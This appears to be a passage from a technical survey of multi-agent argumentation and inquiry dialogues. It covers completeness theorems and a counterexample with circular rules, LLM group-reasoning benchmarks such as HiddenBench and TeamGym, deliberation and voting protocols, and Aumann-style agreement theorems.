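1. An inquiry ends only when both agents close in succession. Under the exhaustive strategy, an agent closes only when it has nothing left to assert or open. A close adds nothing to the commitment stores, so the agent that closed first still has nothing to add when the other closes.
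2. Suppose a literal in the query store is a fact that one agent believes. That agent may assert it until somebody has done so. Since the inquiry has ended, somebody has, and the fact is in the commitment stores.
3. Suppose instead that one agent has a rule leading to a literal in the query store. The agent may open an inquiry on that rule until somebody has done so. Again somebody has, and that inquiry put all the rule's premises in a query store.
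4. Take any argument that the pooled beliefs yield for a literal in the query store, and start from its last rule. By step 3, the agents looked for each premise of that rule. A premise is either a fact, which step 2 covers, or the conclusion of another rule, which leads back to step 3. The argument has finitely many rules, so the recursion ends at facts. The agents can then build the argument from the bottom up.

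Each step infers that an agent made a move because the move was available. This inference is valid only under the exhaustive strategy, since the protocol lets an agent move to close at any time. For warrant inquiries, completeness follows from the same result as soundness, which is that the agents' tree is identical to the pooled tree.

### A gap when rules form a circle

The recursion takes for granted that each inner inquiry finds everything it should before it closes. That can fail when the rules form a circle, because the protocol forbids a second inquiry on the same rule. Suppose two agents have these beliefs, all at the same preference level:

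| Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|
| *b* ∧ *d* → *f* | *e* |
| *a* → *b* | *b* → *c* |
| *c* → *d* | *d* → *a* |
| *e* → *a* | |

A single reasoner with all seven beliefs can derive *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in turn from *e*, and then derive *f*. Suppose agent 1 opens an inquiry on *b* ∧ *d* → *f*, and the numbering that breaks ties follows the alphabet. Agent 2 closes because it has nothing to offer yet. The agents then open inquiries on *a* → *b*, *d* → *a*, *c* → *d* and *b* → *c*, each nested inside the previous one.

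In the innermost inquiry the agents need *b*, but the inquiry on *a* → *b* is still open further out and has not produced anything yet. They therefore close the inquiries on *b* → *c* and *c* → *d* without a result. Agent 1 opens an inquiry on *e* → *a* only after that, which gives them *a* and later *b*. Back in the outermost inquiry, they still need *d*. Agent 1 has *c* → *d* and agent 2 has *b* → *c*, but neither has asserted its rule, *c* is not in the query store, and they have already used the one inquiry allowed on each rule. Both agents close, and the dialogue ends after 23 moves without an argument for *d* or *f*.

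Both agents followed the exhaustive strategy throughout, so the published theorem needs a further condition. It holds if no chain of rules leads from a literal back to itself. Real belief bases may well break that condition. Agents can apply rules only forwards, so a medical belief base that infers infection from fever and fever from infection needs a rule for each, and the two rules form a circle. Warrant inquiries have the same gap, because their proof relies on the inner inquiries being complete.

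The designer could close the gap by letting agents reopen an inquiry whenever the commitment stores have grown since they last opened it. Honest agents can add only finitely many beliefs to the stores, so the dialogue would still end, though it would take more moves.

### Two other complete strategies

Fan and Toni's 2014 theorem compares a verdict with the public record. Their 2012 paper, *Agent Strategies for ABA-based Information-seeking and Inquiry Dialogues*, describes when that record contains enough. A *truthful* agent utters only rules, assumptions and contraries that it holds. A *thorough* agent is truthful and never passes while the protocol allows it another truthful utterance.

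The proof first shows that whether a claim is acceptable depends only on material related to it, meaning anything that could appear in an argument for the claim, an attack on that argument, a reply to the attack, and so on. It then shows that two thorough agents utter all the related material they hold and nothing else. The claim is therefore acceptable given what they utter exactly when it is acceptable given everything they hold. In the jury example, one juror also believes that the second witness is blonde and the first is poor, but neither belief comes out in the 16-move dialogue because neither bears on the boy's guilt.

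Fan and Toni also consider *focused* dialogues, which examine only one way of defending the claim. If thorough agents succeed in a focused dialogue, the claim is acceptable given all their beliefs, and they may have disclosed less than if they had examined every defence. If they fail, the claim may or may not be acceptable. Suppose a claim follows from *a* or from *b*, and the agents can establish only *b*. If they try *a* first, they will stop without a result. Black and Hunter's warrant inquiries have the same weakness when the agents assert a poor root argument first.

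A further result holds even if only one agent cooperates. If an agent keeps uttering every rule and assumption it has that could support the topic, all its own arguments for the topic enter the record, whatever the other agent does. The result does not cover arguments that need beliefs from both agents.

*Tractable Inquiry in Information-Rich Environments*, a 2015 conference paper by Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka, deals with larger groups and with evidence that is contradictory or missing. In its logic, a statement can be true, false, unknown (no source supports it or its negation) or inconsistent (sources support both). Agents assert single rules and facts instead of whole arguments. When an agent asserts a rule, the rule's premises join a shared list of open questions that any agent may answer.

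The strategies differ in how they manage this list. A *narrow-minded* group pursues only premises for which it has no evidence, and removes a question as soon as any evidence arrives. An *open-minded* group pursues every premise and never removes anything. Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka prove that the open-minded strategy is sound and complete, and that the narrow-minded one is neither.

In their counterexample, three agents ask whether to enter a building where a suspect may be. One rule gives a provisional answer about the suspect's whereabouts, so the narrow-minded group drops that question. As a result, one agent never gets to use its rule about an armed suspect and the sound of shots. The dialogue ends with "unknown", while the merged beliefs give "true". An agent that stops looking once it has some answer can therefore undermine completeness without hiding anything.

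| System | Agents | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hunter | Two | Both follow the exhaustive strategy; belief bases are finite and fixed | At most 2*A* + 4*O* − 1 moves for *A* assertions and *O* openings, but *A* can grow exponentially |
| Fan and Toni | Two | Both are truthful and thorough | One rule, assumption or contrary per move |
| Dunin-Kęplicz and Strachocka | Any number *n* | Nobody withholds anything; belief bases are finite and fixed; all use the same vocabulary | At most (*n* + 2)*M* messages, where *M* is the number of relevant rules and facts |

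Asserting single rules can greatly reduce the number of assertions. The agent with 81 beliefs and more than a million arguments would need only 81 assertions in an open-minded inquiry, and two agents would exchange at most 324 messages. The circle of rules is also harmless because every question stays on the list, so the two agents assert all seven beliefs and reach *f*. The drawback is that agents disclose rules even when nobody turns out to have the premises.

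### Why not pool everything at the start?

All three systems are designed to reach the result that a single reasoner would reach from the pooled beliefs. Black and Hunter cite privacy and the burden of transmitting large belief bases as reasons to hold a dialogue instead of pooling the beliefs.

Communication complexity, the study of how many bits two parties must exchange to compute something, makes the second of these precise. Suppose one agent has a table of *K* yes-or-no entries and another knows which entry matters. As Chu and Shen explain, the agent with the table must send on the order of *K* bits if it speaks first. If the other agent asks first, the question takes ⌈log₂ *K*⌉ bits and the answer takes one. With 1,024 entries, asking first takes 11 bits in total instead of roughly a thousand.

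Chu and Shen tested whether two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, could achieve this saving when the agents could deliver only 64 tokens. Both models answered all 100 questions correctly when the agents asked first. When a program instead sent as many table entries as would fit, they answered 74 correctly. But a compact code made whole tables of up to 64 entries fit within the limit, and for these tables asking first no longer helped. So the argument that dialogue reduces the volume of information sent depends on how compactly the designer can encode that information.

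How far do these reasons apply to language models?

Volume matters when each agent has a hospital's records or a large body of source code, but not in the evacuation case, where all the facts fit in 11 sentences. Dialogue also adds computation, since a model must process the earlier messages again each turn. In the mammogram case, the agents needed 17 moves to bring out five beliefs, which they could have pooled in two messages.

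Privacy matters when agents act for different people or organisations, but it gives copies of a model working for the same user little reason to keep facts from one another. A complete dialogue also can keep only irrelevant facts private. The patient's agent must reveal the pregnancy as soon as it bears on the mammogram, so keeping it secret would make the dialogue incomplete.

One reason for dialogue between different language models is that nobody can pool everything they learned in training. This reason doesn't apply to copies of the same model, which already share that knowledge.

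When agents serve one owner and have short lists of facts, putting everything in a single prompt is the obvious choice. The best-known test of distributed reasoning in language models uses such cases, so it is a useful measure of how much a dialogue can lose by comparison.

### HiddenBench

Li and colleagues tested groups of agents on HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks that includes the evacuation case. The groups did far worse than single agents that had every fact. The tasks follow a design from social psychology called the *hidden profile*, in which the shared facts favor a wrong option and the facts that only one member has reveal the right one. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis of such experiments by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, which found that human groups discussed shared information much more than unique information and were less likely to find the right option than groups whose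 members had all the facts.

Li and colleagues wrote three of the tasks, adapted five from earlier studies and had GPT-4.1 generate 200 candidates. They kept a candidate only if GPT-4.1 agents chose correctly at least 80% of the time when given all the facts and at most 20% of the time when given only their own share, before any discussion. Fifty-seven of the 200 passed. A wrong answer after discussion is therefore unlikely to mean that the task was too hard for the model.

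The 15 models came from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families and included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, both from 2025. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, scoring 67.1% after discussion, compared with 98.1% when it had all the facts. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the gap between these two scores was 75 percentage points. GPT-5-Nano gained nothing from discussion. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy with all the facts reliably predicted how well a group of its copies would do.

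Li and colleagues then varied the conditions for groups of four GPT-4.1 agents on three of the tasks:

| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 rounds of discussion | 10.8% |
| 10 rounds | 20.0% |
| 15 rounds | 23.3% |
| 20 rounds | 13.3% |
| Prompt to be cooperative | 20.0% |
| Prompt explaining that agents may have different information | 36.7% |
| Prompt to share all information | 46.7% |
| One of the four agents prompted to dissent | 49.2% |
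| Single agent with all the facts | 73.3% |

The drop at 20 rounds may be chance, since the standard errors are between 3 and 10 points. But nothing in the figures suggests that longer discussions would close the gap. Much of the gap remained even when the agents were told directly to share everything. Dissent helped GPT-4.1, but Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracy on the three tasks fell from 88.9% to 30.6% when one agent had to dissent.

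Larger groups generally did worse. GPT-4.1's accuracy after discussion was 51.4% with three agents, 32.1% with four, 18.0% with five, 28.3% with six and 2.3% with seven. Li and colleagues used different tasks for each size, and only five tasks for each size above four, so the exact figures mean little. Some decline is expected, though, because the tasks are designed to require every hidden fact. One omission can therefore make the whole group fail, just as one early close can break the completeness proof. If each fact had an independent 80% chance of coming out, three agents would bring out all three facts 51% of the time, but seven agents would bring out all seven only 21% of the time.

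### Forcing disclosure

To find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them, Li and colleagues had a program add everything an agent knew to its first message. This amounts to pooling. In a second condition, an extra agent acted as a secretary and summarised the disclosed facts after each round. A third condition used a two-stage protocol. In the first stage, which lasted two rounds, each agent shared one or two facts relevant to the decision and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. In the second, each agent summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then voted. The results below are for 18 tasks:

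| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Free discussion with a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Two-stage protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Both models nearly always chose correctly when they had all the facts, so their errors came mostly from failing to disclose them. Gemini-2.5-Flash must also have sometimes overlooked facts already in the discussion, because the secretary's summaries affected its results, and a summary can repeat only what someone has already said.

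The two-stage protocol is not exhaustive, since an agent in the evacuation case could share at most four of its eight facts. It still brought GPT-4.1 most of the way and raised a third model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, from 4.3% to 74.3%, without telling the agents that their information differed.

These gains might be smaller across the whole benchmark. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 55.0% in free discussion on all 65 tasks, compared with 17.3% on these 18. The test's standard prompt also made omissions more likely, because it instructed agents to keep each message to one or two sentences. The exhaustive strategy doesn't limit how much an agent may contribute over the whole dialogue.

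### Private calendars

A designer could pool the facts in HiddenBench, but not in the scheduling task of Chu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MASBench*. Five agents must find a 20-minute meeting slot that suits all of them, but none may disclose its full calendar. Chu and colleagues compared free discussion with two additions. One was a structured memory that tracked the agent's own free times and the slots that the group had proposed or rejected. The other was a protocol with typed messages, which took the agents from a rough search to proposals and then to a vote.

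| Model | Free discussion | With memory | With memory and protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 1% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 17% | 36.5% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 22.5% | 38% | 63% |
| Qwen-Plus | 13.5% | 40% | 63.5% |

All 200 cases had at least two suitable slots, so an exhaustive dialogue, in which the agents asked everyone about each slot in turn, would always succeed if they answered correctly. It would also reveal more of each calendar the longer it went on. Even the best result in the table falls well short of always succeeding, and the experiment does not show whether the protocol would help without the memory.

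Typed messages mattered less in a second task, where Chu and colleagues split the evidence for a factual question between two agents. Labelling messages as requests, evidence or final answers raised scores by between 0.8 and 7.4 points out of 100 across five models, the four above and Llama-3.1-8B. It also shortened the exchanges by 45% to 73%. With only two agents and one question, a protocol perhaps had less to organise. Most of these models are small or inexpensive, so stronger ones may need less help.

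### Finding the facts in the first place

The completeness theorems assume that an agent can find every relevant belief it has. This is reasonable for a short list of formulas but less so for a long contract. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with tasks based on real legal, financial, medical and software documents. For each task, they identified a minimal set of facts that together supported the right decision, much like the premises of an argument. GPT-5.5 solved every task at least once when it had the whole set.

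They then tested eight language models under three conditions. When the facts were spread across a team and a coordinator chose whom to question, the success rate was on average 22.9 percentage points lower than when one model had all the facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when team members had to find the facts in source documents. In one tax case, a member had to notice in an excerpt that a worker called George had received $5,012. An agent that overlooks such a fact may close the dialogue because it sincerely believes it has nothing to add.

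On the financial tasks, teams also shared more evidence when the coordinator asked broader questions or none at all. A narrow question works like a query store that leaves out a premise, because the member who has the missing fact gets no occasion to mention it. On the tax tasks, however, decisions improved when Park and colleagues withheld messages from members who had documents but none of the necessary facts.

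Park and colleagues also trained models by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Although the reward depended only on the final decision, a coordinator and team members who were trained together developed a compact routine for drawing out information exhaustively. This suggests that training can bring models closer to the strategy the theorems require without anyone specifying it. In a second experiment, without a coordinator, training made members contribute more often. As a result, more of the necessary facts came out on validation tasks from one set of financial documents, but not on held-out tasks from another.

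## What can be proved when agents decide what to do

Agents that have shared every relevant fact can still disagree about what to do because they may have different desires, as Fan (2011) points out in *Agent Dialogues and Argumentation*. Suppose the evacuation agents all know that the school on North Hill is safe but offers little privacy, and that a stadium is more private but less safe. An agent that ranks safety first will choose the school, and one that ranks privacy first will choose the stadium. Neither has made a mistake, and the union of their beliefs does not determine which choice is right.

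The pooled benchmark would be enough to judge the outcome if the agents also shared a ranking of values. Black and Atkinson describe an earlier system of this kind in *Agreeing what to do*, in which agents assert every relevant argument and then apply one common ranking. They class it as joint inference, not deliberation, because the agents' combined knowledge determines the outcome in advance. When rankings differ, a designer needs other standards in place of soundness and completeness. Two plausible ones are that any action the agents agree on is acceptable to all of them, and that they always find a mutually acceptable action if one exists.

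### An eight-stage protocol

McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons presented the first formal framework for deliberation dialogues in *The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2007). Its eight stages already appear in *A Framework for Deliberation Dialogues* (Hitchcock, McBurney and Parsons, 2001):

| Stage | What the participants do |
|---|---|
| Open | Raise the question of what to do |
| Inform | Discuss goals, constraints, relevant facts and the criteria for judging proposals |
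| Propose | Suggest possible actions |
| Consider | Comment on the proposals in the light of the criteria |
| Revise | Change the question, goals, constraints, criteria or proposals, and check facts if necessary |
| Recommend | Put forward one action, which each participant accepts or rejects |
| Confirm | Confirm that everyone accepts it |
| Close | End the dialogue |

The participants can move between stages fairly freely and return to any except Open. They must go through Inform before they make proposals, and they can confirm an action only after someone has recommended it. An inquiry into whether the bridge will flood would fit in the Revise stage, which can contain other types of dialogue.

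These rules guarantee that every participant has publicly accepted any action the group confirms. They do not guarantee that the group will confirm one. Only the Open and Close stages have to occur, so a dialogue can end normally without a single proposal. It can also go on indefinitely, because participants may keep revising and a Close stage takes effect only when fewer than two of them want to continue.

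The 2007 paper adds ten types of move and gives them an axiomatic semantics. It assesses the protocol as a model of human dialogue and by its process and outcomes. Such an assessment can give reasons to think the rules suit deliberation, but it does not prove which action a group will choose.

Hitchcock and colleagues also argue against the common restriction that agents may put forward only what they can justify individually. The best option for the group may be one that no participant can justify alone, so under this restriction the agents might never propose it. Black and Atkinson's system illustrates this problem.

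### Agents that rank values differently

In Black and Atkinson's system, two agents look for an action that achieves a shared goal. They do not mislead each other and have already settled the facts. An argument consists of an action, the goal, a value such as safety or cost, and a sign showing whether the action promotes or demotes that value. Each agent has its own strict ranking of the values.

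Two arguments attack each other if they are for different actions, or if they are for the same action but appeal to different values. Either attack succeeds for an agent only if the agent ranks the attacking argument's value higher. An argument against an action attacks every argument for it, and succeeds unless the agent ranks the attacked argument's value higher. An action is *agreeable* to an agent if at least one argument for it survives, given the agent's own arguments, those the other agent has asserted, and the agent's ranking of values.

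At each turn, an agent takes the first of these steps that the protocol allows:

1. Agree to an action that it finds agreeable.
2. Assert an argument for an action that it finds agreeable.
3. Assert an argument against a proposed action that it does not find agreeable.
4. Close.

The dialogue ends in success after two consecutive agreements to the same action, and in failure after two consecutive closes. In one example, two colleagues settle on an Italian restaurant in five moves, one because it is nearby and the other because it is cheap. Neither has to know how the other ranks distance and cost.

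Black and Atkinson prove that every dialogue terminates, that any action the agents agree on is agreeable to both when the dialogue ends, and that the dialogue succeeds if some action is then agreeable to both. The last result holds because an agent does not move to close the dialogue while it can still assert an argument for an action it finds agreeable. If both agents found the same action agreeable, one could have agreed to it, and the other would have done the same.

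These results concern what each agent knows when the dialogue ends. They do not carry over to the agents' pooled arguments, as another of Black and Atkinson's examples shows. Their example uses abstract values, replaced here with values from the evacuation case. The question is whether to send people to the school.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, highest first | Safety, privacy, speed, cost | Cost, privacy, speed, safety |
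| Arguments for the school | It is cheap | It is safe; people can get there quickly |
| Argument against the school | It lacks privacy | |

If both agents knew all four arguments, they would both accept the school, agent 1 because it is safe and agent 2 because it is cheap. But if agent 1 opens the dialogue and agent 2 argues that people can get there quickly, agent 1 objects that the school lacks privacy, which it ranks above speed. Agent 2 ranks privacy above both speed and safety, so it no longer finds the school agreeable, and under the strategy it cannot mention safety. Both agents then close the dialogue without agreeing, though they would have agreed if agent 2 had begun by arguing that the school is safe.

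Agents can also agree on the wrong action. Black and Atkinson (2011), in *Choosing persuasive arguments for action*, give an abstract example that could describe a choice between the school and the stadium:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking, highest first | Hospital access, space, nearness, warmth | Warmth, space, nearness, hospital access |
| Argument for an option | The school is near | The stadium has plenty of space |
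| Argument against an option | The stadium is cold | The stadium is far from a hospital |

The agents agree on the stadium because both rank space above nearness. Each has an objection that would have changed the other's mind, but doesn't raise it because the agent itself ranks the value behind that objection lowest. If both saw all four arguments, they would reject the stadium and accept the school. As in the mammogram dialogue with the undisclosed pregnancy, every assertion is honest and the result is wrong by the agents' own standards, but here both agents have followed the prescribed strategy.

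The 2011 paper tries to improve on this by having each agent estimate which value will persuade the other. An agent chooses arguments that appeal to that value and lowers its estimate when the other does not agree. Black and Atkinson prove that the dialogue succeeds if an agent has identified the right value and, at some point, one of the actions it finds agreeable is one that both would accept if they pooled their arguments. But success here means only that the agents agree on an action, which could still be the stadium.

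A designer could avoid both failures by requiring the agents to assert all their arguments, including those they find unconvincing, before either may agree to anything. Each agent would then judge the options using all the arguments. Any action they agreed on would be acceptable to both given those arguments, and they would find such an action if one existed. Like inquiry, however, this approach requires full disclosure, and an agent might withhold an argument to get its way.

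Even full disclosure cannot lead two agents to agree if no action is acceptable to both. If each agent has only one argument, the arguments are for different actions, and each agent ranks its own argument's value first, they will never agree. Black and Atkinson suggest a further dialogue in which agents negotiate changes to their rankings. *A dialogical model for collaborative decision making based on compromises*, by Zografistou, Flouris and colleagues, describes agents that look for the decision that requires the least compromise.

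Failures of this kind may be tolerable if they are rare. *An empirical study of a deliberation dialogue system* (Black, 2011) reports simulations of the original system in which the agents started with no arguments in common. The system typically outperformed a basic method of forming a consensus.

### A shared standard for decisions

In *Dialogical Two-Agent Decision Making with Assumption-based Argumentation*, Fan, Toni and colleagues (2014) obtain stronger guarantees by having the agents share a standard. Each agent has one table showing which options have which attributes and another showing which attributes satisfy which goals. Entries can be yes, no or unknown. An option is *jointly dominant* if, according to the merged tables, it meets every goal that any other option meets.

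In their example, two agents choose a place to stay in London that should be cheap, near and quiet. The options are the Ritz and two less expensive places, *ic* and *jh*. Agent 1 knows that *ic* costs £50, which both consider cheap, and agent 2 knows that it is in South Kensington, which both consider near. No option is known to be quiet. The other place in South Kensington, *jh*, costs £70, which agent 2 considers cheap but agent 1 does not. Agent 1's view prevails because it has a higher public trust score, so *ic* is the only jointly dominant option.

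To test an option, the agents hold a dialogue on the claim that they should select it. Fan and colleagues prove that an option is jointly dominant if and only if there is a successful dialogue about it between thorough agents, which truthfully disclose everything relevant. Such agents therefore never endorse an option that isn't jointly dominant, and they can find every jointly dominant option by testing them all.

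There may be no dominant option, though. If *ic* were cheap but not near, and *jh* near but not cheap, each would miss a goal that the other meets, so neither would be dominant. The standard also treats all goals as equally important, so it cannot represent a disagreement between an agent that cares mostly about price and one that cares mostly about location. Fan and colleagues leave such preferences for future work.

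The result also depends on how the designer merges the tables. If agent 2 had the higher trust score, £70 would count as cheap and *jh* would be jointly dominant too. There are three alternative rules for agents without trust scores, and the same happens under the "credulous" one, which accepts whatever either agent affirms. The equivalence theorem holds for all of these rules, so it is not a reason to prefer one to another.

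Disclosing everything relevant also takes many messages. Fan and colleagues used the system to find the most relevant medical paper for a hypothetical patient. Successful dialogues for one patient took 204 messages with two papers to choose from and 6,929 with 32. The programs finished in less than a second, but language models would take far longer.

### When majorities contradict each other

A group that cannot reach unanimity may decide to vote, which Hitchcock and colleagues left for later work. It then has to decide what to vote on. Suppose three agents agree that they should close the bridge if, and only if, the river is just below it and the dam is about to release water:

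| | Is the river just below the bridge? | Is the dam about to release water? | Should we close the bridge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agent's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The group would close the bridge if it voted on the two premises but leave it open if it voted on the conclusion, a conflict known as the *discursive dilemma*. Voting on the premises gives the group coherent reasons for its decision, but two of its three members reject that decision. If the group votes on the conclusion instead, its decision matches what most members concluded, but it cannot explain that decision by the premises most of them accept.

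The two methods also make different errors. Suppose each agent judges each premise correctly 70% of the time, independently of the others and of its other judgment. The chances of the right decision are then as follows:

| Actual situation | Right decision | Vote on premises | Vote on conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both premises are true | Close the bridge | 61% | 49% |
| One premise is true | Leave it open | 83% | 89% |
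| Neither premise is true | Leave it open | 95% | 98% |

Voting on the conclusion is more likely to miss a flood than voting on the premises, which is more likely to close a safe bridge. Which method is better depends on how likely a flood is and how bad each mistake would be, and the protocol cannot determine either.

Pooling the beliefs does not avoid the choice. A union of belief bases shows which statements somebody believes, but not how many agents believe them. In Black and Hunter's logic, if all the beliefs in this example have the same preference level, the one agent that denies the river is high defeats the argument for closing the bridge, even if a hundred others believe the river is high. Requiring unanimity on the action would not help either, because the agents would reach no decision and the bridge would stay open by default.

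### Voting and consensus among language models

Kaesberg compared such rules experimentally in a 2024 master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, which appeared online in 2026. The agents were copies of Llama 3 (2024) with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, each given a different persona, such as an expert in a relevant field.

Under the consensus rules, each agent says whether it agrees with the previous answer, and the discussion ends when enough agents in a row have agreed. The threshold is 50% for a majority, 66% for a supermajority and 100% for unanimity. Under the voting rules, the agents discuss the question for three rounds, each write a final answer and then vote. In a simple vote, each agent chooses one answer, whereas in approval voting it may endorse several. A tie leads to another round, and if the vote is still tied after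 the fifth, the system uses one agent's answer.

The results below are for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The timings are for the smaller model.

| Rule | Ended in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Score, 8B | Score, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | – | – | 99.3% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 53.3% | 75.5% |
| Approval vote | – | – | 26.7% | 14.3% | 59.0% | 43.0% | 50.2% |
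| Majority consensus | 80.0% | 13.7% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 53.2% | 74.0% |
| Supermajority consensus | 79.3% | 14.3% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 54.6% | 71.9% |
| Unanimity | 59.5% | 21.7% | 12.7% | 3.5% | 2.7% | 54.2% | 72.2% |
| One agent reasoning step by step | – | – | – | – | – | 53.1% | 75.5% |

Approval voting did badly mainly because the agents approved of too many answers and the votes kept tying, so its score largely reflects the fallback used for ties. With the smaller model, the other four rules scored within 1.4 points of one another. Their standard deviations over three runs ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 points, so these scores do not show that any of the four is better than the others. None clearly beat a single agent that reasoned step by step. With the larger model, that single agent had or shared the best score on four of the seven tasks.

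Kaesberg concludes that consensus suits tasks that depend on knowledge, and voting suits tasks that depend on logic. The evidence for this is mixed. On a set of murder mysteries, the smaller model averaged 54.8% with voting and 28.4% with consensus, but it had trouble following the instructions under the consensus rules. With the larger model, the averages were 59.6% and 60.9%. (These averages leave out approval voting.)

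Voting still outscored consensus by about 13 points with both models on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. But consensus did better on the unanswerable questions, so the overall result depends on how many of those the test includes.

The comparison also changes more than the decision rule. Voters always discuss the question for at least three rounds and write separate answers, while most consensus discussions end after one round. Both differences could affect accuracy. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, accuracy tended to fall when agents had to talk longer before voting. Average accuracy rose from 58.3% to 62.8% when every agent drafted its own answer at the start.

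All these questions have a correct answer, and no agent has evidence that the others lack. The scores are therefore weak evidence about groups that must combine different facts, and no evidence about which rule is best when agents want different things.

The experiments do offer evidence about how far an agent's consent can be trusted. The agents reached unanimity in only one round in most cases, and Kaesberg observed that they tended to agree with one another. In a separate test, Kaesberg gave individual agents deliberately wrong answers, presented as the proposed solution. On StrategyQA and SQuAD 2.0, the agents challenged roughly 90% or more of these answers, but on the other two question sets they challenged only about 60%. An agent that accepts a wrong answer this readily could also confirm an action that its own values give it reason to reject.

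## Reaching agreement by exchanging probabilities

In a second tradition of provable joint reasoning, which began in economics, agents exchange estimates instead of arguments. Each agent states how probable it thinks a claim is, hears the other's figure and revises its own. The theorems show that idealised agents must end up with the same figure, and some also prove an upper limit on how long this takes. They guarantee much less about whether the shared figure reflects everything the agents know.

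### Why ideal agents cannot agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved the founding theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, have a *common prior*, and have *common knowledge* of their current estimates, then those estimates must be equal, however different the evidence behind them. A common prior means that the agents assigned the same probability to every possible state of the world before they received any private information. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on without end.

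The proof starts with the smallest set of possible states that is common knowledge between the agents. Agent 1's private information divides this set into parts, and since agent 1's estimate is common knowledge, it must equal the same number *q*₁ in every part. The probability of the claim over the whole set is therefore *q*₁. Agent 2's information divides the same set differently, but by the same reasoning the probability over the whole set is *q*₂, so *q*₁ = *q*₂.

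Two agents can know each other's estimates and still disagree, as an example adapted from Aumann shows. A card has a number from 1 to 4, all equally likely, and the agents estimate the probability that the number is 1 or 4. Agent 1 learns only whether the number is above 2, and agent 2 learns only whether it is 4. The card is a 1. Agent 1 is left with 1 and 2, so its estimate is 1/2, and agent 2 is left with 1, 2 and 3, so its estimate is 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, but the estimates are not common knowledge, because agent 2 thinks the card might be a 3, and in that case agent 1 would not know agent 2's estimate.

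Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, turned the theorem into a dialogue. The agents take turns announcing their estimates and revise them after each announcement. If they have a common prior and each could have received only finitely many different pieces of information, they reach a common estimate after finitely many steps. With the card, they need four messages:

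| Message | Agent | Estimate | What it makes public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | Nothing, because agent 1 would say 1/2 whatever the card |
| 2 | 2 | 1/3 | The card is not a 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | The card is not a 3, or agent 1 would now say 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1/2 | The agents agree |

Agent 1 gives the same probability twice, but agent 2 learns something only from the second announcement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis also construct dialogues in which both agents repeat conflicting probabilities for any chosen number of steps, then suddenly agree.

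Each agent treats the other's figure as a clue to what the other has seen, which makes this process unlike haggling. A review on the forum LessWrong, which shares the 1982 paper's title, *We Can't Disagree Forever*, gives a case in which splitting the difference fails. Someone flips a biased coin twice. The coin is equally likely to favor heads or tails, and it lands on its favored side 90% of the time. Each of two agents sees one of the flips, chosen at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both put the chance that the coin favors heads at 90%. When the first announces this, the second should raise its estimate to about 94%, because the two may have seen different flips. If they also said which flip they saw, they could do better still, settling on 90% if it was the same flip and about 99% if it was not.

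### Agreement without the answer

Agents can also agree on a probability without sharing the evidence that would settle the claim. Suppose two agents each privately toss a fair coin, and the claim is that the coins match. Whatever each agent sees, it estimates the probability at 1/2. They therefore agree from the start and learn nothing by exchanging estimates, although one of them could settle the question by reporting its toss. Chu and Shen's customer order, in which one agent knows which connector was ordered and the other knows which was delivered, has the same structure. A complete inquiry dialogue could not end this way, because the results of the tosses would be premises of an argument about whether the coins match.

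Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis prove that such cases are rare. If the prior is chosen at random, then with probability 1 the agents reach the estimate that their pooled information supports in one step. For example, if each coin lands heads 51% of the time, an agent that sees heads says 51% and an agent that sees tails says 49%, so the first announcement reveals what that agent saw. This works only if agents compute and report exact figures. If two language models both say "about 50%", neither learns what the other saw.

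### How many messages agreement takes

A finite number of steps may still be too many. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, gave a limit in 2005 for approximate agreement, in which the estimates differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates reach this point after at most

1/(δε²)

messages. For estimates within 10 percentage points of each other with 90% probability, ε and δ are both 0.1 and the limit is 1,000 messages. It does not depend on how much the agents know.

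The proof tracks the square of the agents' estimates, averaged over all the states that the prior allows. When an agent hears the other's estimate and updates, the average square of its new estimate exceeds the average square of the estimate it heard by the average squared difference between the two. As long as the agents differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises the average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so at most 1/(δε²) such increases can occur.

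In a second version, each agent sends only "high", "medium" or "low" instead of an exact number, to show how its estimate compares with that of an imaginary listener who shares the prior and has heard only the conversation. The limit on the number of messages is still proportional to 1/(δε²), but a larger constant in the proof, which Aaronson did not try to reduce, raises the limit in the example to about three million.

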